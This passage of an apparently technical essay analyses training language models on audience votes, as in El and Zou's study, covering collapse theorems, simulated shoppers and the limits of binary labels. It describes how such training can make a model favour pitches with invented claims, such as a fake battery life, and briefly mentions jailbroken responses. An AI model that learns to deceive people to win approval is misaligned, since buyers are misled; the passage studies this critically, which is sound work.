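The share of vivid true pitches rises for five rounds and then falls. Their quality hasn't changed, but by then the typical competing pitch is no longer plain. El and Zou trained for only one round, so their experiments correspond to the second row of the table.

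Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out where such a process ends. They had image generators in mind. Midjourney, for instance, shows four pictures for each prompt, and users choose one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures went into a public dataset, JourneyDB, and later models may train on them. In Ferbach and colleagues' K-choice model, a user sees $K$ outputs and picks output $x_k$ with probability

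$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \cdots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula extended to more than two options, with $r$ as the hidden score, or reward. If the next model fits the chosen outputs perfectly, the probability of output $x$ changes from $p_t(x)$ to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = K\,p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{v(x)}{v(x) + v(x_1) + \cdots + v(x_{K-1})}\right]$$

Here $v(x) = e^{r(x)}$ is the strength of output $x$, and the average is over $K-1$ other outputs drawn from the current model. With $K = 2$, this average is the chance that $x$ beats one fresh draw, which gives the update rule above.

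Their central lemma concerns the average strength. Each round raises the average by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\left[e^{r(x)}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the first model can reach. Strengths of 1, 1.5 and 2.25 for the three kinds of pitch almost reproduce the example (the invented kind then beats the plain kind 69% of the time instead of 70%). The average strength starts at 1.275, and the lemma guarantees a rise of at least 0.035. The actual rise is about 0.051.

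The average can't rise above the score of the strongest pitch, so the variance has to shrink to zero. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the first model gives the highest-reward outputs some probability, the probability of all other outputs falls towards zero. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions to one another. A real audience is seldom exactly indifferent between two outputs, so ties probably won't preserve much variety.

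Sampling more candidates speeds up the process. In the limit of many candidates, $t$ rounds of selection produce the same distribution as reinforcement learning that maximises the reward minus a KL penalty with weight $1/t$. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, so each further round has the same effect as lowering the penalty's weight.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, simulated choices selected 2,500 of them, and the generator trained on those. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed a plane, planes came to dominate the output within ten rounds.

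The more instructive run used the classifier's confidence as the reward, whatever class it was confident about. This reward isn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares drifted further and further apart. This is an example of the covariance result in a trained model, although with pictures rather than text.

Audiences change too, and their tastes may follow what the model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) is an attempt to model this. It finds that when training uses only selected outputs, any output with even a slight advantage eventually dominates. The process can end in several different states, each with a single surviving output.

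### Keeping some of the original data

The collapse theorem assumes that every training example is a selected output of the latest model. In Ferbach and colleagues' analysis, mixing in data from a fixed source still leaves the average strength higher than at the start, but the model's divergence from that source stays bounded if the source supplies enough of each round's data. For $K = 2$, it has to supply more than half. In their experiment with the confidence reward, training on two thirds real images and one third selected generated images kept the ten classes at roughly equal shares, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

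In the three-pitch example, suppose each round's training data is 60% pitches from the original model and 40% new winners. The shares then settle at 55.8% plain, 31.8% vivid and true, and 12.4% invented. Invented pitches no longer take over, but their share stays above the original 10% for as long as the voting continues. Pitches that people had written and checked would work better than the original model's, because some of the original model's pitches also contain invented details.

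In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extend the theory to audiences whose members differ and sometimes choose inconsistently. This disagreement doesn't prevent the collapse. They also find that without a fixed source, small changes in the reward can greatly change the end point, which makes sense if two outputs are nearly tied and only one can remain. Their stability proof requires the fixed source to supply more than $1 - 1/K$ of the data, again over half when $K = 2$.

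*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proves a more optimistic result, that selecting with several different reward functions can preserve a stable mixture of outputs. How a developer combines the votes probably matters. If twelve of twenty shoppers always prefer pitches about the guarantee and the other eight always prefer pitches about sport, the majority label favors the guarantee every time. The eight then have no effect on training, even though the audience is varied.

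### Voters with other motives

Some votes may not reflect real preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to make bad choices on a competitor's platform, so that the competitor's model learns the wrong preferences. A fraction $\phi$ of the voters follow a hostile reward $\tilde{r}$, and the rest follow the genuine reward $r$. The bounds on the change in average genuine strength then have two terms, one proportional to $(1-\phi)\,\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]$, as before, and one proportional to $\phi\,\mathrm{Cov}[e^{r}, e^{\tilde{r}}]$.

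If the two rewards are positively correlated, the model still improves by the genuine standard and eventually reaches the maximum. If they are negatively correlated, Wei and Zhang can no longer guarantee this, and the average may oscillate or move away from the maximum. Mixing in real data isn't enough to rule this out, because their lower bound then falls below the average strength of the real data.

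Suppose a single shopper decides each comparison between two candidates, and one shopper in five works for a rival and always picks the pitch that a genuine shopper would have rejected. Then $W$ becomes $0.8W + 0.2(1-W)$, which shrinks every covariance by 40%. Invented details reach 11.8% after one round instead of 13%, because genuine shoppers liked them and the rival's votes partly cancel that preference. The rival would need more than half the votes to reverse the direction of training.

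### How real training differs

The most doubtful assumption is that the model fits the selected outputs perfectly. Gui and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8b, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They sampled eight responses to each prompt, had a reward model choose the best, and fine-tuned on the winners with the same loss as RFT. A model that fit the winners perfectly would have beaten the original about 89% of the time. Even with 106,754 training dialogues in one of their two tasks, they saw "only marginal improvement". Adding a second loss term that also used the worst of the eight responses raised the win rate on that task to around 85%. The winners evidently contained enough information to improve the model, but plain fine-tuning used little of it.

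El and Zou had about a hundredth as many examples, and they trained only small additions to the model's parameters. Their largest excess win rate for RFT over the baseline was 6.3 points, well below the ceiling of 16.7. Part of that gap could also come from noise in the votes or from pitches that were too similar to tell apart, so the win rate alone isn't enough to determine how closely the model fitted the winners.

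They also had only one winner per anchor. A model can't learn the full distribution of winning pitches for the smartwatch from a single pitch, so it has to learn what winners for different products have in common. A habit that helps with watches, headphones and cables will probably show up more clearly in its output than one that helps only with watches. Having one winner per product also means that selection can act only on differences between two pitches for the same product, so a pitch gains no advantage from having a more popular product.

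Training can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the audience. If the model writes its candidates at a temperature of 0.7, the training texts are already less varied than its output at temperature 1. Fitting them perfectly would make its output at temperature 1 less varied even if every shopper voted at random. The covariance result also applies to patterns in the model's reasoning, because El and Zou's winning outputs included their thinking blocks.

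A majority vote, however, can make selection much stronger than individual preferences suggest. The percentages in the three-pitch example describe the decision of the whole audience. Suppose they instead describe each of twenty shoppers who vote independently, with a coin toss settling ties. A vivid true pitch that each shopper prefers to a plain one with probability 60% then wins the majority vote about 81% of the time. A pitch with an invented detail, which each shopper prefers to a plain one with probability 70%, wins about 97% of the time. After one perfectly learned round, the share of pitches with an invented detail would be 17.5% instead of 13%, although an individual shopper would still prefer the new model's pitch only 52.4% of the time. El and Zou's simulated shoppers probably voted more alike than independent shoppers would, so the true effect of pooling their votes lies between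 these two cases.

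## Audience preference as a training target

RFT moves a model towards whatever its audience picks, so its effects depend on who is choosing, between what, and with what information. Audience preference, as a training target, is the probability that a randomly drawn member of a particular audience picks one message over another:

$$P(m \succ m') = \sum_x q(x)\,P_x(m \succ m')$$

Here $q(x)$ is the share of the audience that belongs to type $x$, and $P_x(m \succ m')$ is the chance that someone of that type picks $m$ when offered both. Different people, a different question or an extra fact about the product can all change this probability even if both messages stay the same.

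Audience preference is a fact about behaviour. It is separate from whether a message is true, how good an expert would think it, and whether the audience would later stand by its choice, although these are often correlated.

### Purchases and returns

Suppose a shop shows each of two pitches for the refurbished smartwatch to 1,000 visitors. Pitch A invents a three-day battery life. Pitch B mentions the heart-rate monitor and the refund guarantee, both of which appear in the product listing. The battery really lasts a day and a half. These are the (hypothetical) results:

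| | Pitch A | Pitch B |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 60 | 50 |
| Returns | 24 | 5 |
| Watches kept | 36 | 45 |

Pitch A wins if the shop labels the pitches by purchases, and pitch B wins if the shop waits a month and counts the watches that buyers kept. Both labels record what the audience did, but RFT would train on a different pitch in each case.

To find out whether pitch A is true, the shop has to compare it with the watch. Returns are unreliable evidence. A buyer who never swims won't discover that the water resistance was exaggerated, and another buyer may return an accurately described watch because it is too small.

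An expert's opinion of quality is also different from audience preference. A copywriter might admire pitch A's style, or mark it down for a claim that will lead to refunds. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Let AI Entertain You*, give an example from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. For an email about a local petition, ChatGPT wrote the subject line "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" The existing system used the first words of the post, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". They considered ChatGPT's line more informative, but it got only 56% of the other line's click rate, and they thought it looked like marketing.

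The 24 people who returned the watch chose pitch A, but most probably wouldn't choose it again knowing the true battery life. Some of the other 36 would, perhaps because they charge their watch every night anyway. To measure what buyers endorse on reflection, the shop would have to tell them about the battery and ask them again. Counting returns is easier but misses people who keep a disappointing watch because sending it back is a nuisance.

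The votes of El and Zou's simulated shoppers correspond to the purchases in the table. The experiment has no equivalent of a return, because the shoppers never receive a watch.

### How much RFT gained

El and Zou tested each trained model against its baseline on the evaluation anchors. The table gives RFT's excess win rate, in percentage points:

| Model and audience | Sales | Elections | Social media |
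|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographic | +0.08 | +2.41 | +5.44 |
| Llama, biographic | +6.26 | +4.16 | +2.82 |
| Qwen, demographic | +3.99 | +3.99 | +2.37 |
| Llama, demographic | +8.82 | +5.50 | +5.10 |

All twelve gains are positive, but their sizes vary a lot. Llama's sales pitches improved most with both audiences, and the gain of +8.82 is just over half of what one perfectly learned round could produce. Qwen's gain of +0.08 is close to zero. If it is a share of individual votes, it amounts to about 16 out of 20,480.

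El and Zou give no margins of error for these win rates. With 1,024 independent anchors, the 95% margin is at most about 3.1 points either way, and eight of the twelve gains exceed it. This margin covers only the variation from sampling anchors. Results might also vary between training runs, and El and Zou appear to have trained each model only once per task and audience.

They also fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini itself, so that one model both wrote the messages and simulated the audience. RFT gained 8.08 points on sales and 1.66 on social media with the biographic audience, and 4.85 and 3.22 with the demographic audience. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the elections job as unsafe.

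### What "a 6.3% increase in sales" means

In El and Zou's simulation, shoppers chose the trained Llama model's pitch 56.3% of the time and the baseline's 43.7%. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* presents this result, +6.26, as a 6.3% increase in sales, but the number of purchases couldn't rise because the prompt makes every shopper buy one of the two. The abstract pairs the sales figure with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but that figure is for the model trained with text feedback. The rise for the RFT model was 5.7%.

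Other percentages describe the same votes equally well. The trained model's pitches got 12.5% more votes than an even split would have given them, and 29% more than the baseline's pitches got, but none of these percentages measures a change in units sold.

The effect on a real shop depends on what its visitors would otherwise have done. If they had already decided to buy the watch, a better pitch would sell no more watches. If most of them leave without buying anything, the increase in sales could be much larger than 6.3%. Suppose 3% buy after reading the baseline's pitch, and the Bradley–Terry model also describes the choice between buying and leaving. The trained model's pitch has 1.29 times the strength, so about 3.8% would buy, and sales would rise by more than a quarter. This estimate is probably too high, since someone who doesn't want a watch may not care how well the pitch describes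 it.

Vote shares in the elections task have a similar problem. The prompt tells voters that two candidates are running, but both statements come from one politician's biography. The voters therefore choose between two presentations of the same person, with the same party and record, which rarely happens in real elections.

### Dorothy goes shopping

The character biographies contain little about shopping. Dorothy's mentions her aunt and uncle and the red slippers she should take to see the Wizard of Oz, and the *Galaxy Quest* actor's is mostly about how much he hates being typecast. In the prompt, each character has to choose a product "considering your character", so gpt-4o-mini has to make up preferences that the biographies don't include, such as Dorothy's views on smartwatches.

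El and Zou drew all five attributes in the demographic profiles from uniform distributions. Ages run from 16 to 70, and a 16-year-old is as likely as a 50-year-old to have a high income and a high level of education. A real shop's customers would have a different mix of ages and incomes, and their incomes would depend on their age and education.

El and Zou use the second audience as a check on the first, and RFT's gains hold with both. However, gpt-4o-mini simulates both audiences, and it judges the final comparisons as well as the training pairs. If gpt-4o-mini has an unusual bias, such as one toward a certain kind of opening sentence, that bias could raise the win rate with either audience, whether or not people share it.

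Even the wording of a persona can matter. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. When GPT-5.2 played both sides, rewriting the same persona in a more descriptive format cut cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. For a DeepSeek model, the largest effect of persona format was 7.7 points. Ye and colleagues tested how stable simulations are rather than how well they match people, and the game is very different from shopping. Still, their results are a good reason to test several ways of writing the shoppers' profiles.

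### How well simulated audiences match real ones

The most favourable evidence comes from product research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier et al., 2025) compared simulated consumers with 57 surveys about personal care products, each with 150 to 400 human participants. The models answered in ordinary sentences, which the researchers converted into ratings. With GPT-4o, the correlation with the human results reached 90% of the maximum possible given how consistent people's own answers are. This is impressive, but the models were rating different product ideas, which probably differ more than two pitches for the same watch.

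*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a comparison of simulated and human choices in 78 design tasks. Simulated and human participants had the same favourite in 53% of tasks, and the distributions of their choices differed significantly in 44%. The simulated choices were usually more evenly spread than the human ones, but in a few tasks every simulated participant chose the same design while people were divided.

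Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, separate two ways for a simulated audience to go wrong. It may contain the wrong mix of people, or it may give the wrong answers for the people it contains. Suppose half of the simulated shoppers are under 40, compared with only 20% of real customers. These are the percentages who choose pitch A:

| | Real customers | Simulated shoppers |
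|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 70% | 80% |
| 40 and over | 45% | 50% |
| Whole audience | 50% | 65% |

The simulation is 15 points too high. Half of the error comes from having too many young shoppers, and half from wrong answers within each age group. Giving the age groups their correct weights lowers the simulated figure to 56%, which still favors pitch A, although real customers are evenly split. Correcting the answers requires data from real people.

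So replacing Dorothy with a realistic customer might not help much. Tigre and Souto cite a 2026 study by Taday Morocho and colleagues, in which adding personas to more than 70,000 simulated survey responses brought almost no overall improvement. They also cite work by Peng and colleagues on "digital twins", simulations of particular people based on at least 500 of each person's earlier answers, which found a correlation of only 0.20 between twin and person. Good averages can also hide large errors for some groups. In an earlier study, Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to simulate American voters and found correlations of 0.90 or more overall, but about 0.02 in 2020 for political independents, who are often of special interest to campaigns.

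Simulated consumers tend to rate products too positively, but this doesn't affect a forced choice between two pitches if it inflates both ratings equally.

Three Spotify researchers, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), ran the closest test of El and Zou's audience in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. They used gpt-4o-mini to predict the results of headline experiments from Upworthy, a news site whose archive records how often people clicked on different headlines. The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the human effect. If a new headline raised clicks by ten per thousand views, a prediction with this bias would show a rise of about four. A majority label depends only on the direction of the effect, so an audience like this could still pick the right winner, but it would poorly estimate how much the winner gains.

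Persson and colleagues could close the gap by calibrating the predictions against human clicks. For this to work on new experiments, the simulated response has to capture everything about the text change that affects real people. Invented claims could easily break this condition. If real shoppers look up the battery life and the simulated ones can't, two pitches with the same number of simulated votes could sell very differently. The relationship between simulated and human responses also has to stay the same as in the calibration data, which is doubtful if training leads the model to write pitches unlike any in that data.

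### The test with human participants

El and Zou ran one experiment with real people, on the sales task. They recruited 40 participants through Prolific, a paid survey service. Half answered questions about 25 products, and the other half about 24 different products. Each question showed a pitch from the trained model and one from the baseline, in random order, and asked "Which description would make you more likely to buy the product?"

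Each survey contained two attention checks, such as an instruction to select yellow. Nineteen participants per survey passed both, leaving 38 valid participants. They skipped six questions and made 925 choices, of which 520 (56.2%) favored the trained model. El and Zou report a two-sided p-value of 0.000156, the probability of a result at least this far from an even split if every choice were an independent coin toss.

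But the choices weren't independent. Each person answered about 24 questions, and someone who dislikes the trained model's style could vote against it throughout. Each pair of pitches also got about 19 answers, which tend to agree when one pitch is clearly better. El and Zou don't report how strongly the answers were correlated. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value would rise to about 0.04. If answers about the same product also had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trained model's pitches probably were more popular, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

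El and Zou also point out that the human result, 6.2 points above an even split, closely matches the 5.93 points in simulation. Some of this closeness is luck, because the human figure has a margin of error of about 3.2 points either way, even assuming independent answers.

The trained model in this experiment was Llama with text feedback, so El and Zou have no human results for a model trained with RFT alone. They also didn't test Qwen, campaign statements or social media posts on people. The participants, like the simulated shoppers, bought nothing, so they couldn't be disappointed by the product.

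### Real clicks

Nextdoor tried something close to RFT with real users in 2023. Zeng and colleagues sent some users a subject line written by ChatGPT for a post and others the existing one, and compared click rates. They picked a winner only if the rates differed by more than 10% and the post had been sent at least 300 times. This gave about 50,000 training examples, and the ChatGPT line won in 40% of them.

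They then fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model on the winning lines. A reward model trained on the same clicks scored its output at least as high as the existing line in 84.29% of test cases, compared with 44.58% for ChatGPT. But ties counted as successes, and most of the model's lines were identical to the existing ones. The paper gives the share of copies as 72.11% "out of these 84.29%", which could mean that either about 12% or about 24% of the model's lines were both new and at least as good. Since the existing line was the winner in 60% of the training examples, it makes sense that the model learned to copy it. The model can't do this in El and Zou's version of RFT, because it writes both candidate responses itself.

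Zeng and colleagues therefore kept ChatGPT as the writer and used the reward model to choose between its line and the existing one for each email. These are the effects on user sessions, relative to the existing lines:

| Subject lines | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, written from scratch | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT, told to extract a line from the post | −2.8% |
| The same, with the reward model choosing | +1% |

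The final system also raised the number of weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. The reward model predicted the winning line only about 67% of the time, which was evidently enough to be useful. Nextdoor checked the model's accuracy daily and retrained it if accuracy fell by more than 10%. A follow-up paper, *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), explains that users' tastes change over time and differ between networks. A model trained on last year's clicks may reflect preferences its audience no longer has.

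In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) retrained Meta's ad-writing model using click rates. They collected past adverts that differed only in their text and trained a reward model on which version had the higher click rate. They then used PPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against the reward model, with a penalty for length because its adverts tended to be too long. In a ten-week trial in early 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one trained only to imitate good adverts. The click rate was 6.7% higher with the new model.

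This 6.7% is a relative rise in clicks, from roughly 3.1% of views to 3.3%, or about two more clicks per thousand views. It is a very different quantity from El and Zou's 6.3%. The statistical evidence is moderate, with a p-value of 0.03 and a 95% range from about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers had to approve each text before Facebook showed it, which may have kept some false claims out. The researchers used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are rarer and give noisier data. Their main results cover clicks, views and the number of adverts, so they can't show whether the adverts were accurate or the buyers satisfied.

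A more recent system at Meta leaves the writing model unchanged. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, used a model trained on past experiments to guide an off-the-shelf language model towards promising texts, then tested the texts on real users. Their main experiment compared 40 AI-refined texts with 10 written by people. The best AI-refined text got 45.1% more engagement than the best human one, and in two further experiments the gaps were 46.7% and 36.2%. AI-refined texts also ranked in the top six places in the main experiment, but this would happen by chance about 24% of the time, because they made up four fifths of the entries.

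The text the predictive model ranked first finished 43rd out of 50. Its top 30, however, included five of the six texts that beat the best human-written one, so Lee and colleagues recommend using such a model to make a shortlist and letting real users pick the winner. RFT can also work with some bad picks, because it learns from many winners at once and random mistakes partly cancel out, but averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias. If gpt-4o-mini consistently picks a style that human shoppers dislike, a larger training set will only make the model learn that style more reliably.

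## What one binary label leaves out

The case against binary labels rests on three premises. The first is that once the model has written its two candidate responses, the audience affects the RFT update only through the label, which determines which response the model trains on.

The second premise is about quantity. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If pitch A has probability $p$ of winning, the label carries

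$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and only 0.47 at $p = 0.9$. El and Zou's 1,024 training anchors therefore yield at most 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes, about their audience. That is enough to store one sentence of 128 plain characters. (If they dropped tied votes, each anchor would have three possible outcomes, and the maximum would be 1.58 bits.) The training texts are much longer than this, but the model wrote them. The audience contributed only the choice within each pair.

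The third premise is that very different judgements produce the same label. Twenty shoppers can vote in 1,048,576 different ways, and pitch A wins outright in 431,910 of them. The shoppers' reasons could differ even when their votes are identical.

One label can't show why a response won. A language model may still guess well, because its earlier training included a lot of advertising, from which it could have learned that buyers like guarantees. But it would make the same guess without the label. Many labels together might reveal more, because a feature that recurs among the winners stands out.

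Keeping more of the vote would raise the limit:

| Record kept | Most bits per anchor | Most for 1,024 anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | 128 bytes |
| Number of votes for pitch A | 4.4 | 562 bytes |
| Twenty votes with the voters' identities | 20 | 2,560 bytes |

The vote count has 21 possible values, from 0 to 20, and carries 4.4 bits only if all of them are equally likely. If every shopper voted by tossing a coin, most counts would fall near ten, and a count would carry about 3.2 bits. A record of how each of the twenty shoppers voted would then carry the full 20 bits but no information about the pitches. More bits are useful only if they depend on something the shop wants to know.

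Here are three hypothetical votes with the same label:

| Pitch A | Pitch B | Votes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the refund guarantee clearly | Never mentions what the watch does | 20–0 | A |
| Invents a three-day battery life | Keeps to the description | 11–9 | A |
| Confusing | Equally confusing | 11–9 | A |

RFT gives all three winning pitches the same weight. The vote count would distinguish the clear, true pitch from the other two, but it wouldn't distinguish the pitch with the invented battery life from the confusing one. To tell those two apart, somebody would have to compare each pitch with its description, or ask the shoppers whether they wanted either product.

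Information is lost at three stages. A shopper who picks pitch A doesn't record which sentence she liked, how much she preferred that pitch, or whether either pitch was any good. Reducing twenty votes to a majority label removes the margin and the voters' identities. RFT then leaves out the text of the losing pitch. This last loss results from the training method, since the label identifies which of the two pitches lost. DPO uses the same labels and trains on both pitches.

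### Which part of the pitch worked

Suppose pitch A has a Bradley–Terry score 0.5 higher than pitch B's, so it wins 62% of votes. Its guarantee might have added 0.8 while a silly line about adventure subtracted 0.3, or the guarantee might have added 0.2 and the adventure line 0.3 because shoppers enjoyed it. The votes would look the same, and in both cases RFT would make both sentences more probable.

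Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested whether it helps to reward specific parts of a text instead of only the whole. In their cleaner experiment, on toxic language, they used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Perspective, an automatic classifier, scored the model's text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). One version gave a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity when that sentence was added.

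The sentence rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The two versions therefore differ only in where the reward arrives. Averaged over prompts, the toxicity of the worst of four samples was 0.192 before training. It fell to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards, and the text was also more fluent.

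This is good evidence that crediting specific parts of a text helps when someone can identify which parts deserve the credit. Perspective can score any fragment of text, but it is much harder to tell how much the second sentence of a sales pitch changed Dorothy's mind.

The second experiment used human feedback on answers to factual questions. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences with false or unverifiable claims, and missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error and combined them in reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also trained a single reward model on ordinary pairwise preferences from the same annotators.

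The results favour detailed feedback, but by less than the paper's title suggests. On 200 test questions, annotators judged the answers from detailed feedback more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. When they compared overall quality, detailed feedback won 30.5% of cases and lost 24.5%, or 61 wins to 49. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear in about three out of ten experiments. The models were also small and are now old.

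One result directly supports El and Zou's complaint. Training on whole-answer preferences reduced factual errors but increased irrelevance, repetition and incoherence compared with the starting model. Detailed feedback reduced factual errors without this side effect. The preferred answers evidently had some of these flaws, and the preference labels did not separate the flaws from the answers' factual accuracy.

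El and Zou say that detailed annotations are costly. Wu and colleagues report that detailed marks and comparisons both took about six minutes per question, but in that time annotators either marked one answer in detail or made all six comparisons among four answers. A single comparison therefore took much less time than marking one answer in detail.

### How strong the preference was

A binary label gives a narrow win the same status as a landslide. This can lead to bad choices when a model has to use one style for several products. Suppose a plain style and a flashy style have the following values to buyers, on some scale that the shop can't see:

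| Product | Plain | Flashy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 5 | 6 | Flashy |
| Headphones | 5 | 6 | Flashy |
| Cable | 5 | 0 | Plain |
| Total | 15 | 12 | |

The flashy style wins two comparisons out of three, but the plain style is worth more in total. If the flashy values were 9, 9 and 4, the labels would be the same, but the flashy style would be worth more, with a total of 22 to 15. No method that uses only the labels can choose the better style in both cases, however many times it repeats the comparisons.

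*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves a general version of this. It treats a pretrained model as a collection of strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which query. The model can't tell every query apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them. The paper shows that for any such model and any training method, there is some goal for which even unlimited, error-free comparisons produce a result well short of the best available. The ratio of the best available result to the one achieved grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

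The proof uses voting theory, with queries as the voters and strategies as the candidates, so the result holds even when everyone agrees about every individual response. However, this is a worst-case result. Some bad goal exists for each training method, but the theorem does not establish whether selling electronics is one of them.

Their experiment shows the kind of behavior that binary labels might wrongly discourage. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one direct and one that doubled back to check its own steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as a human annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Double-checking wastes time on most easy problems but is very valuable on a few hard ones, so it can lose most comparisons and still be the better habit. Accuracy in advertising might be similar, if an honest pitch usually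 loses by a little but occasionally prevents many returns.

Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that, in theory, keeps the shortfall below a fixed factor by adding a small number of numerical ratings to the comparisons. The number of ratings grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. The paper leaves open how to collect ratings that measure the true value well enough.

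El and Zou's vote counts already give a rough measure of preference strength. If twenty independent shoppers follow the Bradley–Terry model, a vote of 11–9 suggests a score gap of about 0.2, and 16–4 suggests about 1.4. But these estimates depend on the relationship the model assumes between the size of a preference and how often people choose against it. Without that assumption, a 20–0 vote may mean that all twenty shoppers preferred pitch A only slightly. Zhao and colleagues point out that a developer would need to know this relationship in advance, and they prove that the comparisons remain insufficient under a different version of it.

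A shop could use the counts by training on both pitches, each weighted by its share of the votes. At 12–8, pitch A would get a weight of 0.6 and pitch B 0.4. Averaged over many pairs, this is equivalent to letting one randomly chosen shopper decide each comparison, but with less noise. In the earlier example with three kinds of pitch and twenty independent shoppers, invented details would reach 13% of the output instead of 17.5%, but the new model's pitches would win fewer individual votes. A shop that wants quick gains may therefore prefer the majority label.

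### Who preferred it

A 12–8 vote for pitch A could come from twenty similar shoppers who each have a 60% chance of picking it, or from twelve parents who always pick it and eight runners who never do. In the second case, the shop would do better to write two pitches. The count is the same in both cases, but a record of who voted for what would show the difference after a few products, as long as the same shoppers kept voting.

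Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is absent from the training data. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company behind it asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of its customers are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

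Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points per user on average, but users vote against it by four to one.

Their main theorem shows that if a developer pools everyone's comparisons and fits a Bradley–Terry reward model, the model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. This differs from ranking by average value, as the grant shows. The quantity $W$ in the RFT update rule is similar to the Borda count, but it weights each rival by how often the baseline writes it. El and Zou take a majority vote before averaging, so a pitch that beats every rival 11–9 does as well in training as one that beats every rival 20–0.

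Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each annotator had used. Wide ranges showed where the two aims conflicted. Favouring responses with reliably good scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer "jailbroken" responses, which a chatbot gives when a user has tricked it into ignoring its safety training.

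This is evidence that disagreement is worth measuring, although their method detects disagreement without recovering anyone's identity. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict unusually sharply. El and Zou's shoppers differ only in the biographies that gpt-4o-mini reads before it votes, so their identities may contain less information than one would expect from the 20 bits.

### Whether either pitch was any good

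When both pitches are bad, a forced choice still produces a winner. A shop could fix this by letting shoppers answer "neither" or by asking them to rate each pitch separately.

A "neither" option would let El and Zou drop pairs in which neither pitch was worth copying, much as GRPO drops problems with only wrong answers. Dropping those problems accounted for most of GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE, so a "neither" option might well help here too.

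However, ratings and direct choices can favour different responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people, and separately GPT-3.5-Turbo, to rate responses one at a time from 1 to 7. They also collected pairwise choices between the same responses, with "equal" as a third option. The choices implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct choices in 58% of comparisons for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

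Some of this is less dramatic than it sounds. A disagreement includes cases where the ratings were equal and the direct choice had a winner, so it isn't always a reversal. Two people making the same pairwise choice often disagree as well. But the conflict also affected the finished systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, and used each to pick the best of several responses. These are the gains in win rate over the original model, in percentage points, with people as the judges:

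| Reward model trained on | Judged by choices | Judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 11.2 | 4 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5 |

Training on choices worked better when the test used choices, and training on ratings worked slightly better when the test used ratings. El and Zou use forced choices for both training and evaluation. If they trained on ratings instead, their win rates might fall even if the pitches improved.

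### The losing pitch

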